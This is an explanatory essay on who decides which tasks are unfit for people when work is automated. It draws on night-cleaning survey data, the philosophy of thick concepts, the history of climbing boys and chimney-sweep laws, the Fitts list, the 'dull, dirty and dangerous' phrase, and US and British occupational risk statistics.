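# Who decides which tasks are unfit for people when work is automated

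## What does it mean to call a task unfit for people?

Employers, engineers, trade unions and workers sometimes argue that a piece of work is too dangerous, tedious or degrading for a person to do. This is an unfitness claim, which holds that people should not have to do a task because of what it does to them or what it implies about them. Such claims are not always about automation. Nineteenth-century campaigners made one about children in coal mines to argue for a law. In arguments over automation, the claim presents removing a person from a task as a favour to that person. Roboticists have a stock phrase for such tasks, "dull, dirty and dangerous", but they seldom explain it. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026) examined 919 robotics publications that use the phrase and found a definition of any of the three words in only 2.7% of them.

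### Tasks and jobs, automation and augmentation

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as scrubbing a corridor or drafting a report. A job combines many tasks with a wage, a schedule, colleagues and a manager. Automation means that a machine or program does a task with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that it helps a person who remains responsible for the task. One machine can do both. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes a robot that put stray books back in a bookcase by itself and, later in the same visit, folded a duvet with a human cleaner, each holding a corner. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) reports that such services are still mostly a way for companies to gather data.

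People often claim that a job is unfit for people and then automate one of its tasks. At Chalmers, a technical university in Sweden, robots scrub the large open floors of one building while the cleaners do the detailed work. The manager Henrik Friman said in Chalmers' *Robots on a dirt hunt on campus* that cleaning "wears on the body in the long run". That may well be true of the job, but the case for a scrubbing robot depends on the narrower claim that scrubbing open floors contributes to the wear. Friman does go on to say that those floors are physically demanding. Injury figures for the whole occupation can't establish the narrower claim, because they don't separate the effects of scrubbing from those of bending under desks.

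### Three senses of "unsuitable for humans"

Calling a task unfit for people can mean that they do it badly, because they tire, lose concentration or call in sick. It can also mean that the task harms them, through injury, illness or lost sleep. Or it can mean that the task demeans them, lowering their standing in other people's eyes or their own, even if they do it well and stay healthy. For example, chauffeurs' work need not injure anybody, but sociologists class it as socially tainted because it is servile, as Nakajima and colleagues recount.

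Only harm and demeaning treatment support the claim that a task is unfit for people. The complaint that people perform a task badly is about the output, and comparing error rates and costs can largely settle it. In practice, speakers mix these senses. Friman also pointed out that robots don't fall ill or take holidays. That is a good reason for a university to buy one, but it has nothing to do with protecting workers from physical strain. The few definitions in the robotics literature mix the senses too. One refers to jobs "not best suited for a human operator", and another to roles that users "may not be interested in taking on themselves".

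The different senses of "unfit" call for different responses. If a machine does the task better than people do, the obvious response is to use the machine. If the task harms people, any measure that stops the harm is enough. If it demeans them, automating it would end that, but so might treating the people who do it with more respect, or requiring everyone to take a turn.

### The five steps of an unfitness claim

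An unfitness claim sounds like a single statement. Anyone who makes one has in fact taken five steps, often without noticing all of them:

1. A fact: the task has some feature or effect, such as lost sleep or a raised risk of injury.
2. A threshold: this much of it is too much.
3. A group: the people for whom it is too much, who may be all humans, everyone now doing the task, or only some of them.
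4. An authority: the speaker is in a position to say so on the group's behalf.
5. A remedy: the right response is this one (in arguments for automation, a machine) and not another.

Someone can accept one step and reject the next. They might agree that a task injures people but think the injuries are too rare to matter, or accept every step except the proposed remedy and ask for higher wages instead.

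Cleaning offices at night is a possible example. The data come mainly from UNI Global Union's *Working Against the Clock*, a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 cleaners in 32 countries. Nearly seven in ten night cleaners reported too little sleep, compared with three in ten of those who work only days, according to the European Cleaning Journal's *UNI Global survey* (2024). Nearly 46% of night cleaners said their schedule harmed their mental health, compared with 30.3% of day cleaners. Among women, 43.4% of those on the night shift sometimes felt unsafe, compared with 30.4% of those on the day shift.

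The survey relies on questionnaire answers, and the union federation that commissioned it had campaigned for daytime cleaning for over a decade. Only about 13% of the respondents, a little over 300 people, regularly worked nights, and cleaners who take night shifts because they are short of money may sleep badly for other reasons too. Still, the difference in sleep is large. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, has separately classified night shift work as "probably carcinogenic to humans", though on limited evidence from humans. Better studies could settle most of the remaining doubts, but they would also have to separate the effects of working at night from those of cleaning. The survey compares cleaners with other cleaners, so the harm it identifies comes from the hours rather than the cleaning itself.

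The amount of lost sleep that makes a task unfit can hardly be zero, since three in ten day cleaners also sleep too little and all cleaning would then be unfit. IARC's classification does not supply a threshold either, because it grades the strength of the evidence for a hazard, not how much risk is acceptable. IARC itself described night work as essential in health care and transport when it announced the classification. Few people conclude from the cancer finding that nobody should nurse at night. They accept a risk on a hospital ward that they might refuse in an empty office, because patients need care overnight, while cleaning can wait until morning. Research can inform this judgement about whether the purpose justifies the risk, but it cannot settle it.

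It is hard to say how many cleaners work outside the day shift by choice. Over half of those who do cited economic necessity, around a quarter said that no day shifts were available, and a third said that working only days would not suit their family life or studies, with some evidently giving more than one reason. A small minority prefer evenings or nights because the building is empty and calm or because their days are free. UNI Global Union (2023) counts seven in ten as having no alternative. *How non-daytime workdays affect cleaning professionals*, published by the robot maker Avidbots, draws on the same survey but also counts parents who work nights to look after children by day as having no choice. If those parents are included, few cleaners on these shifts chose them, but otherwise a sizeable minority has arranged their lives around the shift. The dispute is over how limited a person's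 options must be before taking the best of them stops being a choice, and another survey would not resolve it because nobody disputes the parents' circumstances.

Someone also has to speak for the people who do the task. "The body was created to rest at night and not to work", said a British night cleaner quoted in The Brussels Times' *Out of the shadows*. That cleaner has experience of the work but may not speak for a colleague who likes the quiet. The union represents many cleaners but also wants to win a campaign, and Avidbots wants to sell a robot. Most day cleaners said they would not move to nights even for better pay, but people who dread night work are the most likely to have avoided it. Evidence can show what each speaker knows and stands to gain, but it can't settle whose view should prevail when they disagree.

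The same survey has led to opposite recommended remedies. UNI wants cleaning moved to the daytime. In July 2025, its European arm and the employers' federation EFCI jointly asked the European Commission to promote this change, according to Cleanzine's *Uni Europa & EFCI issue joint response to EU's Quality Jobs Roadmap*. They cited a French study in which over 70% of office users supported daytime cleaning, and an Estonian client that spent more than €40,000 a year keeping the lights on for night cleaners. Avidbots acknowledges that daytime cleaning will take time to arrive and offers its floor-scrubbing robot in the meantime. There are other remedies besides these two.

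| Remedy | In night cleaning | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Move the shift into the day | Physical strain, and the loss of extra pay for nights |
| Better pay | Raise the night premium | Lost sleep |
| Rotation or sharing | Spread the night shifts over more people | The night shift itself, in smaller doses |
| Abolition | Clean less often, or leave some rooms alone | The income of cleaners who lose hours |
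| Automation | Have a robot scrub the floors | Every task the robot cannot do |

Redesign also covers smaller changes. OSHwiki, the reference site of the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends time buffers, enough staff for the workload and some freedom for cleaners to set their own priorities.

Trials could show how much better cleaners sleep under each arrangement and what each one costs, but not how much sleep a night premium is worth to someone who needs the money. They could also expose a gap in the argument for the robot. If the harm comes from working at night, a machine that takes over the floors helps only the cleaners who no longer have to come in then, not those who stay to do the toilets and desks. Avidbots suggests that its robot lets managers schedule cleaning at times that suit their staff. That would close the gap, but much of the benefit would then come from the rescheduling.

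### Words that describe and judge at once

In everyday speech, a single word such as "drudgery", "menial" or "degrading" usually expresses both the fact and the threshold. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. Thick concepts both describe and evaluate, whereas thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate with hardly any description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which praises her and also describes her as willing to face risk. "Drudgery" describes work as repetitive and outside the worker's control, and a speaker who uses the word is normally criticizing the work too.

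Philosophers disagree about whether a word that both describes and evaluates can be split into those two parts, which would let a researcher measure the description and leave the evaluation to others. R. M. Hare thought it could. On his view the description fixes what the word covers and the evaluation is added to it, so a person who enjoys routine can accept the description and reject the evaluation. Philippa Foot objected in 1958 that accepting some descriptions commits a person to the evaluation. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out, applies her argument to a word whose values many people reject. A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still decline to condemn it as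 lewd. Similarly, a person can agree that scrubbing is repetitive without pitying whoever does it.

John McDowell's argument against separating description from evaluation is more troublesome. An outsider might learn a description of everything a community calls by some thick word without grasping why its members admire or condemn those things. McDowell thought this outsider could not predict how they would apply the word to new cases. Many philosophers have concluded that the two are fused and that no analysis can separate them.

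An outsider might misjudge refuse collection, for example. In US Department of Labor data that Nakajima and colleagues cite, 57% of collectors say they continually make repetitive motions, and only 39% report freedom to determine their tasks, priorities or goals. By those two measures the job is drudgery, yet in interview studies collectors name the variety of tasks as one of its most captivating features. A defender of separation can answer that the outsider only got the description wrong, by counting motions instead of tasks.

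Elstein and Hurka (2009) offer a better defence in *From thick to thin*. They accept McDowell's point that evaluation helps to decide what a thick word covers, but deny that this makes its descriptive and evaluative parts inseparable, because the description may specify only a general type of property. On their account, someone who applies a favourable word to a thing calls it good and attributes its goodness to properties of that type. The word's meaning leaves open which properties of the type make things good. Two people can therefore mean the same thing by "just" even if one thinks equal distributions are just and the other thinks distributions according to merit are.

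If "bad" replaces "good" in the formula, to call a task degrading is to say that it is bad and that it has some properties that make any task with them bad. These properties must concern how the worker stands towards other people. Long hours alone could not make a task degrading, because they are the wrong type of property. Having to fetch a manager's coffee might, and whether it does is an evaluative question.

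Each view implies a different way of measuring unfitness. If Hare was right, researchers can use a checklist to record repetition, autonomy and injuries. They can then report, in line with the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's position, that if drudgery means repetitive work without autonomy, the task is drudgery. If Elstein and Hurka are right, a checklist can rule tasks out, but somebody must still judge which of the remaining features count against a task. If the parts are inseparable, researchers have to understand the outlook of the people who use the word, which in practice means spending time with them. They must also decide whose outlook to learn, since people often call other people's work "menial".

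Nagel's conditional form still involves value judgments. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova points out that someone has to choose which definition goes after the "if", and that similar choices recur down to the details of a research protocol. She calls findings that depend on such choices "mixed claims", and her examples include claims about dignity at work. She warns that researchers may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they have chosen one. She reports that a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

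*Democratising Measurement* describes three options for researchers who do notice. They can turn the word into a technical term and give up its everyday force, make the value judgement themselves and defend it openly, or decide the word's meaning through a legitimate process that includes the people the research may affect. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the inclusive process, other things being equal, and tried it with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us to define "thriving" together. A study of degrading work on this model would ask cleaners what should count as degrading, as well as how degraded they feel. One project with one charity shows that the method is feasible, but it will be harder to use on "degrading", because cleaners, employers and robot makers have money at stake in the definition.

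## How did sparing people bad work become a reason to automate?

Writers imagined machines taking over people's work long before anyone proposed it for the workers' sake. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Politics* imagined every tool doing its own work on command, like the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus. If shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre without a hand to guide them, Aristotle wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

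Aristotle's sentence about tools that work by themselves was part of his explanation of why a household needs slaves. He regarded a slave as a living tool, so a tool that worked by itself would save the master from having to own one. He was not asking whether weaving was bad for the weaver, though people now often quote the sentence as an early vision of machines freeing workers.

He went on to argue that slavery suits people whose business is to use their bodies and "who can do nothing better", and that a master's rule is good for them. He admitted that nature often fails to match souls to bodies, and that the quality of a soul is hard to see. That leaves no reliable way to tell who the natural slaves are, but he kept the category. He was most concrete about the benefit to masters. Those who can afford a steward to manage their slaves are free to take up philosophy or politics.

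### The climbing boys

In Britain, a campaign over chimney sweeping made workers' suffering a reason to build a machine. According to Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851), chimneys had once been wide enough for a servant to stand inside and push a broom up. Later flues were much narrower, and master sweeps sent children up them. A boy climbed by pressing his knees and elbows against the sides, with an older boy below to catch him. The skin on his knees and elbows tore, and it could take many months to harden.

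A House of Commons committee heard evidence on chimney sweeping in 1817. John Cook, a master sweep with a good reputation, said that most boys were unwilling to climb at first. He made them climb by threatening to return them to parents who could not afford to keep them, and sometimes with a rod. Other witnesses described masters and older boys using pins and lighted straw. Cook wrapped new boys' knees and elbows in cloth until they got used to the work, but Mayhew reports that even some of the better masters dismissed padding as "newfangled nonsense".

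By then campaigners had been promoting a mechanical substitute for over a decade. In 1802 the Society of Arts, now the RSA, offered a prize for one. The following year, reformers including William Wilberforce founded a society whose long name began "Society for Superseding the Necessity of Climbing Boys". Soot had to be removed because it catches fire, and as long as only a child could fit up the flue, even householders who pitied the boys could defend hiring them as necessary. They could no longer do so if a machine could clean the flue.

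George Smart, a timber merchant, won the prize with the scandiscope, a brush that a person could operate from the fireplace. It was cheap, weighed no more than a musket and could clean all but the most crooked flues. When wet, it could also put out a chimney fire, a job otherwise done by a boy with a damp cloth.

The master sweeps were the main obstacle. The campaigners subsidised their machines, gave prizes for the number of flues swept and advertised the masters who used them. According to the RSA, masters responded by misusing the brushes to turn customers against the machines. The society's inspectors had counted about 200 master sweeps in London, with some 500 apprentices. The masters probably saw a cheap brush that a housemaid could operate as a threat to their whole trade.

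Some householders did not want the change either. Some worried that the brush would spread soot over their furniture, and owners of crooked flues faced the cost of altering them. Cook told the committee that almost all master sweeps advertised "small boys" for register stoves, which suggests that customers were asking for boys. In 1809 the campaigners stopped trying to win over the trade. They set up new sweeps with machines and encouraged owners of large houses to buy machines for their servants to use. The brush gradually spread in London and beyond, but boys were still sent up chimneys.

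Parliament legislated repeatedly to protect chimney sweeps' apprentices, but according to UK Parliament's own history, the early Acts failed because there was no means of enforcing them. In the preamble to the *Chimney Sweepers Act 1834*, Parliament acknowledged that the 1788 Act had proved "insufficient". The *Chimney Sweepers Regulation Act, 1864* tried a different rule, under which children under ten could work for a sweep only on the sweep's own premises.

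| Act | Main rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | No apprentices under 8 | Masters sent up their own younger children, and officials accepted false ages |
| 1834 | No apprentices under 10; nobody under 14 to clean chimneys | Widely ignored |
| 1840 | No apprentices under 16; nobody under 21 to climb | Widely ignored |
| 1864 | No children under 10 at work in customers' houses; nobody under 16 present during sweeping | Ineffective |
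| 1875 | Every sweep to hold a police certificate | The practice ended |

Accounts of the 1834 Act differ. The table follows UK Parliament, but the summary in *1875 Chimney Sweepers Act* gives ten as the minimum age for climbing. The final Act followed the death of a climbing boy, George Brewster, in 1875. It required sweeps to get a licence and the police to enforce the law, according to London Museum's *Chimney sweeps’ soot-stained past*.

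The practice continued for more than seventy years after a workable machine was invented. The brush made a ban easier to defend, and the RSA's history goes further, crediting it with making a ban possible. That is plausible but hard to test, because the brush was already on sale whenever Parliament debated prohibition. The brush alone clearly was not enough, and licensing made the difference. Reformers had asked for licensing before there was any machine. The bill that led to the 1788 Act would have licensed every master and registered every apprentice, but Parliament removed those requirements.

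The campaigners' claim that the work was unfit was also narrower than later claims of this kind. They objected to children climbing flues, but most of them didn't object to grown men sweeping chimneys, which men went on doing with brushes. Adults made the claim on the boys' behalf, and few people would object to that when the boys were as young as four and the alternative was hunger.

### From children to everybody

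Oscar Wilde extended the argument to adults in "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891, online at CELT, University College Cork's archive of Irish texts). His example was sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind, which he thought nobody could do with dignity. "Man is made for something better than disturbing dirt", he wrote. He wanted machines to do all work of that kind, including mining coal, stoking steamships, cleaning the streets and running messages on wet days.

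Wilde mostly claimed that such work demeans people, though he also called it mentally and morally injurious. He did not let the sweeper decide, although his test for injury, whether the worker takes pleasure in the task, would seem to allow it. He wrote that to sweep the crossing with joy "would be appalling", so on his view both a miserable sweeper and a cheerful one prove that the work is degrading. Wilde may have been right about sweeping slush, but nothing a sweeper told him could have counted against his view.

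Wilde also went straight from the misery of the work to replacing the worker with a machine. Much of the misery in his example comes from the eight hours and the wind, which shorter shifts and a shelter would have eased. He did see that the machine could make matters worse. If one man owns a machine that does the work of 500, he wrote, the 500 go hungry and the owner keeps the proceeds. His case for automation therefore depends on common ownership of the machines, a condition that people who use his sentence about dirt usually leave out.

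Wilde agreed with the Greeks that civilisation needs slaves to do its "ugly, horrible, uninteresting work", but he thought human slavery was wrong and argued that the slaves should be machines. He kept Aristotle's idea of a leisured class living off the work of others, but wanted everyone to belong to it.

### Work for "the ox"

Aristotle's other idea, that some people are made for such work, also survived into the industrial age. The American engineer Frederick Taylor applied it to the loading of pig iron in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). Taylor described a gang of about 75 men at the Bethlehem Steel Company who picked up bars weighing about 92 pounds each and carried them up a plank into a railway car. He thought a man fit to do this regularly had to be "so stupid and so phlegmatic" that his mind resembled that of an ox.

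In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor accepted that loading iron was monotonous, but he treated it as unfit only for intelligent people. An alert man, he wrote, would be unsuited to what would "for him" be "the grinding monotony" of the work. His remedy was to select somebody else. He also had a remedy for exhaustion. He thought a keen worker left to himself would wear himself out before noon, so a supervisor should make him rest at set intervals. Neither remedy involved a machine, and the rests served to get more iron loaded.

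Taylor had poor evidence for comparing the labourers to oxen. He took their willingness to do the job as a sign of what they were like, when many labourers had few other jobs to choose from. He also undermined the comparison by reporting that his model worker, whom he called Schmidt, was building himself a house before and after his shifts.

Eric Hoffer, a philosopher who worked as a longshoreman, attacked the same assumption in 1951, in a piece that Nakajima and colleagues quote. He wrote that people suppose "dull people are particularly suited for dull work" and that brilliant people cannot bear routine. He pointed out that Einstein developed the theory of relativity while working as a clerk in a Swiss patent office. Einstein's example does not prove much about routine in general, and a patent clerk's work was much more varied than a pig-iron handler's. But Hoffer wrote about manual work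 from experience, which Taylor's managers and Wilde's readers did not have.

Taylor and Wilde both inferred what the work meant to the worker by looking at the work, but they reached opposite conclusions. Taylor's view implied that the handler didn't need to be spared anything, while Wilde's implied that there was no point in asking him what the work meant to him.

### Wiener's warning

By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers could design factories that needed few workers. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, considered how this would affect the people in them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) protested against the "inhuman use of human beings", by which he meant organisations in which all the orders come from above and nothing goes back up. Automation does not obviously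 fix this, because a factory could automate its dullest tasks and still give the remaining workers no say.

In the revised edition of 1954, he predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would end abruptly. He thought this might turn out well, because such tasks are so "deadly uninteresting" and losing them might give people the leisure to develop. But he also thought people might spend that leisure on things as trivial as most radio and films.

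He considered automatic control indispensable in plants too dangerous for many people to work in, such as those handling materials for atomic energy. He also argued that it is better to plan for an emergency in advance than to leave it to the "excited judgment" of somebody on the spot. This second reason is about how well people perform, so it would hold even if the operator were perfectly safe.

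Wiener also compared machines to slaves, but drew a much bleaker conclusion than Wilde had. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions, so he expected unemployment worse than in the 1930s. He thought the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established, and no such depression came in that time. But his account of how firms would choose what to automate did not depend on that forecast. He wrote that industrialists would install the machines wherever they expected a quick profit, whatever the long-term damage. On that view, the tedium of a task might be a good reason to be glad that a machine had taken it over, but it would seldom be the reason a firm had automated it.

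Wiener did try to involve workers. In a 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, the UAW, he warned that cheap computing machines would lead to "the factory without employees". Among the writers discussed so far, he is the only one known to have taken the matter to workers' representatives before the machines arrived.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts proposed a way to divide work between people and machines based on ability rather than on whether the work made people suffer. Their report on air traffic control listed people as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. It listed machines as better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine operations, calculating and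 doing many things at once. Engineers still call this the Fitts list, and many textbooks have turned it into a rule that each task should go to whichever does it better.

On this list, a task is unfit for people only if machines do it better. The list assigns routine work to machines because they repeat it quickly and consistently, regardless of whether controllers enjoy it. It doesn't mention danger or dirt. By this rule, whichever does a task better should do it, even if that leaves people with dangerous tasks and gives pleasant ones to machines. The allocation also changes as machines improve. Pattern recognition clearly belonged to people in 1951, but it no longer does.

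Critics soon objected to the comparison itself. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and should not be compared as rival components. Once designers describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine, he pointed out, they can usually build a machine that does it better. In the best-known criticism, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody has chosen those remaining tasks to suit a person or make up a reasonable job, so they may be an arbitrary collection. They often include watching the machine in case it fails.

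Fitts's group advised great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, so the criticism applies better to the way designers used the list. It is also a serious problem for anyone who justifies automation as a way to spare people bad work. If technical difficulty determines which tasks people keep, they will keep some of the worst because those are hard to automate, and lose some of the best.

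### From "3K" to "dull, dirty and dangerous"

The phrase that roboticists now use refers again to workers' suffering. *The Future Is Rosie?* (Riek and Irani, 2025) traces it to the Japanese term "3K", for jobs that are *kitanai* (dirty), *kitsui* (hard) and *kiken* (dangerous). Better-off people avoided these jobs, and employers gave them mostly to migrants and to lower-class workers such as the *burakumin*, who descend from outcast communities.

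The English words may not come so directly from the Japanese ones. Nakajima and colleagues found the English words in robotics publications from the early 1980s, while "3K" became a catchphrase in Japan only towards the end of that decade. The meanings also differ, since *kitsui* means gruelling, and a gruelling job need not be dull. Higher pay or more staff could make a gruelling job tolerable, whereas "dull" suggests that the task itself is at fault and that a machine, which cannot be bored, is the natural solution. Other English versions replace "dull" with "demeaning", "demanding" or "difficult", each of which is a different complaint.

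Riek and Irani argue that exploitative conditions and contempt for the workers, rather than the work itself, make many jobs "dirty" or "dull". They connect the phrase to an old habit among the European and American middle classes of ranking manual work below mental work, and housework and care below craft. They accept some uses of it, and agree that robots are well suited to clearing mines and cleaning up hazardous waste. Their paper is openly partisan and borrows a technique from union organising, teaching people counterarguments to claims they are likely to hear. But the origin they describe raises a fair question about the English phrase. If a job is bad because only people without alternatives will take it, automating it leaves those people with one fewer option.

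### Who has been deciding?

Nakajima and colleagues examined 919 peer-reviewed papers in English, published between 1980 and 2024, from two large engineering libraries and a wider index. From each paper, they extracted the sentences containing the words, along with the three sentences before and after. One of them then recorded any definitions, jobs and tasks.

| What the paper did | Papers | Share of 919 |
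|---|---|---|
| Defined at least one of the three words | 25 | 2.7% |
| Named a specific job | 80 | 8.7% |
| Cited a source for the idea | 194 | 21% |

Checking the citations did not help much, because only 15 of the cited works contained a formal definition. Many papers named a task instead of a job, but the task was often as broad as "home care" or "space exploration", so readers have to guess which part is dull and which is dangerous. Use of the phrase has grown steadily, and faster from 2008.

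The 80 papers that named a job mentioned 96 kinds, most often pilots, soldiers and farmers. Flying is a strange example of work that nobody wants, since people spend years and a lot of money training to do it. Military uses probably explain why pilots appear so often. Over a third of the citations concerned drones, and most of the papers that defined each word separately did so for military use. In the US Defense Department's drone plans of the early 2000s, a dull mission was an extremely long flight and a dirty one passed through contaminated air. These definitions are clear and make sense for reconnaissance aircraft, but they don't help decide whether a robot should take over a care worker's or a farmer's tasks.

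The study's search left out books, company documents and government reports, which might contain some of the missing reasoning. Authors who do not define "dull" may still have thought about it carefully, and a stock phrase in an introduction may have had no influence on what the researchers built. Only one person did the annotating, although spotting a job title or a definition takes little interpretation.

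Even so, the people who classified work as unfit were mostly those who proposed to automate it, and reviewers did not require them to give grounds. Of the 919 papers, 839 named no job, so a reader could not identify the workers concerned, let alone ask them, and 725 gave no source that a reader could check. Nakajima and colleagues, who themselves work at the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which everyone uses the same three words and nobody notices that they may disagree about which jobs the words describe. They still want to keep the phrase because roboticists already know it, and they offer a framework for checking it against injury data and workers' own accounts. In its summary of the paper, the institute acknowledges that this is only one of many ways to choose what to automate.

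## How much danger makes a task unfit, and who sets the limit?

Governments count deaths and injuries at work, so "dangerous" looks like the easiest of the roboticists' three words to check. Drawing on occupational safety statistics, Nakajima and colleagues define dangerous work as work that results in injury or a risk of harm. Read literally, that definition covers nearly every job. In 2024, injuries at work killed 13 registered nurses and 17 food service managers in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. Someone still has to decide how much danger is too much, and part of that decision comes early, in the choice of what to count.

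### Counting deaths and injuries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* gives this formula for deaths:

Fatal injury rate = (deaths ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000,000

A hundred thousand people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 200 million hours, so the result is deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. For injuries and illnesses that don't kill, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* uses a smaller base, which gives cases per 100 full-time workers:

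Nonfatal rate = (cases ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction*, which leaves out homicides and suicides, reports 459 deaths in US farming, forestry, fishing and hunting in 2024, over about 4.4 billion hours of work. That is 20.9 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers (200 million hours), or a chance of about 1 in 4,800 that a person working full time would be killed that year. The rate for all industries was 2.9 per 100,000.

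Choices in the formula affect which jobs look dangerous. Until 2007 the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided deaths by the number of people employed, which made part-time jobs look safer than they were because part-timers work fewer hours. The bureau's *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) excludes deaths from illness unless an injury brought them on. It therefore leaves out a worker who dies of leukaemia after years of breathing benzene, but it includes the 410 people who died of a drug or alcohol overdose at work in 2024, although the task may have had little to do with their deaths.

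It also matters whether one looks at the rate or the total. Truck and delivery drivers had 950 deaths in 2024, at a rate of 25.7, while loggers had 51, at a rate of 110.4. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would automate driving first, but someone who thinks nobody should have to run an extreme risk would start with logging. Aircraft pilots died at almost the same rate as refuse collectors, so people must consider more than the rate when they call a job unfit.

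Fatal injury rates in small occupations vary a lot from year to year. The 2023 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian occupations with high fatal work injury rates*.

| Occupation | Deaths, 2023 | Rate, 2023 | Deaths, 2024 | Rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground mining machine operators | 6 | 13.9 | 12 | 35.6 |
| Structural iron and steel workers | 9 | 19.8 | 14 | 37.8 |
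| Logging workers | 52 | 98.9 | 51 | 110.4 |
| Truck and delivery drivers | 984 | 26.8 | 950 | 25.7 |

Mining machines probably did not become more than twice as deadly in a year. If the underlying risk produced an average of nine deaths a year, chance would put the count between six and twelve in about three years out of four. The hours are uncertain too, because they come from a sample of households. The loggers' death rate rose even though one fewer logger died, because their estimated hours fell. The bureau treats the count of deaths as exact and calculates a margin of error only for the hours. That is reasonable for describing last year, but anyone deciding whether a job is too dangerous wants to know the underlying risk.

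*Dangerous jobs*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives elephant trainers as the extreme case. The United States had about 600 of them, and in some years two died, a rate of 333 deaths per 100,000. In most years none died, and the same job would have ranked among the safest. The bureau now publishes a national rate only for occupations with at least five deaths and 40 million hours of work, the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers. It also declines to name the "most dangerous" jobs, saying that "dangerous" has no universal definition. Its rates are for whole occupations, so they can't show whether a task such as felling trees is more dangerous than driving the logs away.

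Deaths are hard to hide, and the bureau's staff and their state partners reviewed more than 25,500 documents to establish the 5,070 deaths of 2024. Statistics on lesser injuries come mostly from employers, who recorded 2.4 million cases in 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers. That was the lowest count since the series began in 2003 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records*, 2026). Injuries fell by only 1.5%, while recorded respiratory illness fell by two-thirds as Covid cases declined. In the commentary *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (2026), Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, asks whether the people and systems that produce the counts can still track what happens in warehouses and nursing homes.

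Official injury figures have long been open to doubt, and Nakajima and colleagues cite estimates that the databases miss up to 70% of injuries. Some workers are afraid to tell a supervisor. Others can't afford the time off that would get an injury recorded, or don't realize that their work caused a bad back. The gaps are probably largest where workers have the least power, so the figures may make some of the worst jobs look safer than they are. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that roboticists look for opportunities where underreporting is likely. That is a sensible way to find dangerous work, though underreporting is as good a reason to inspect a workplace as to automate it.

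A job exposure matrix avoids some of these problems. It is a table that scores how intensely people in each job are exposed to each hazard. Researchers use it for chemicals, noise, heavy demands and lack of control over the work. A hazard can appear in it without anyone reporting an injury, which helps with diseases that take decades to develop. But everyone with the same job title gets the same score, so a cleaner who never touches solvents is scored the same as one who handles them. Even a complete matrix would not show which scores are too high.

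### Two official limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out numerical limits on risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. For a member of the public exposed to a risk for the sake of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for anyone. Between these limits, employers must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE still publishes the document as the approach its inspectors use.

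HSE says such boundaries come out of "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders". The limit for workers goes back to HSE's work on nuclear power stations and reflects international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control, so it seldom has any effect. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in British construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, excluding sea fishing. American logging is a rare case near the limit. A full-time logger's risk of death was just below the British limit in 2023 and above it in 2024, although one fewer logger died than the year before.

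In the middle region, the decision also depends on cost. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. If 1,000 workers each run a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, removing that risk prevents one death every ten years on average, so it is worth about £100,000 a year. Regulators can require employers to spend more than that, until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE's framework thus combines a fixed ceiling, which protects each person regardless of cost, with a calculation that allows some deaths because preventing them would cost too much. HSE combined them because a ceiling alone tends to rest on worst cases, and a cost calculation alone puts no limit on the risk one person may have to bear.

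Public feeling can override both. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activity centres, although the risk of death had been low. People evidently expected more care from someone in charge of teenagers than the death rate alone would justify.

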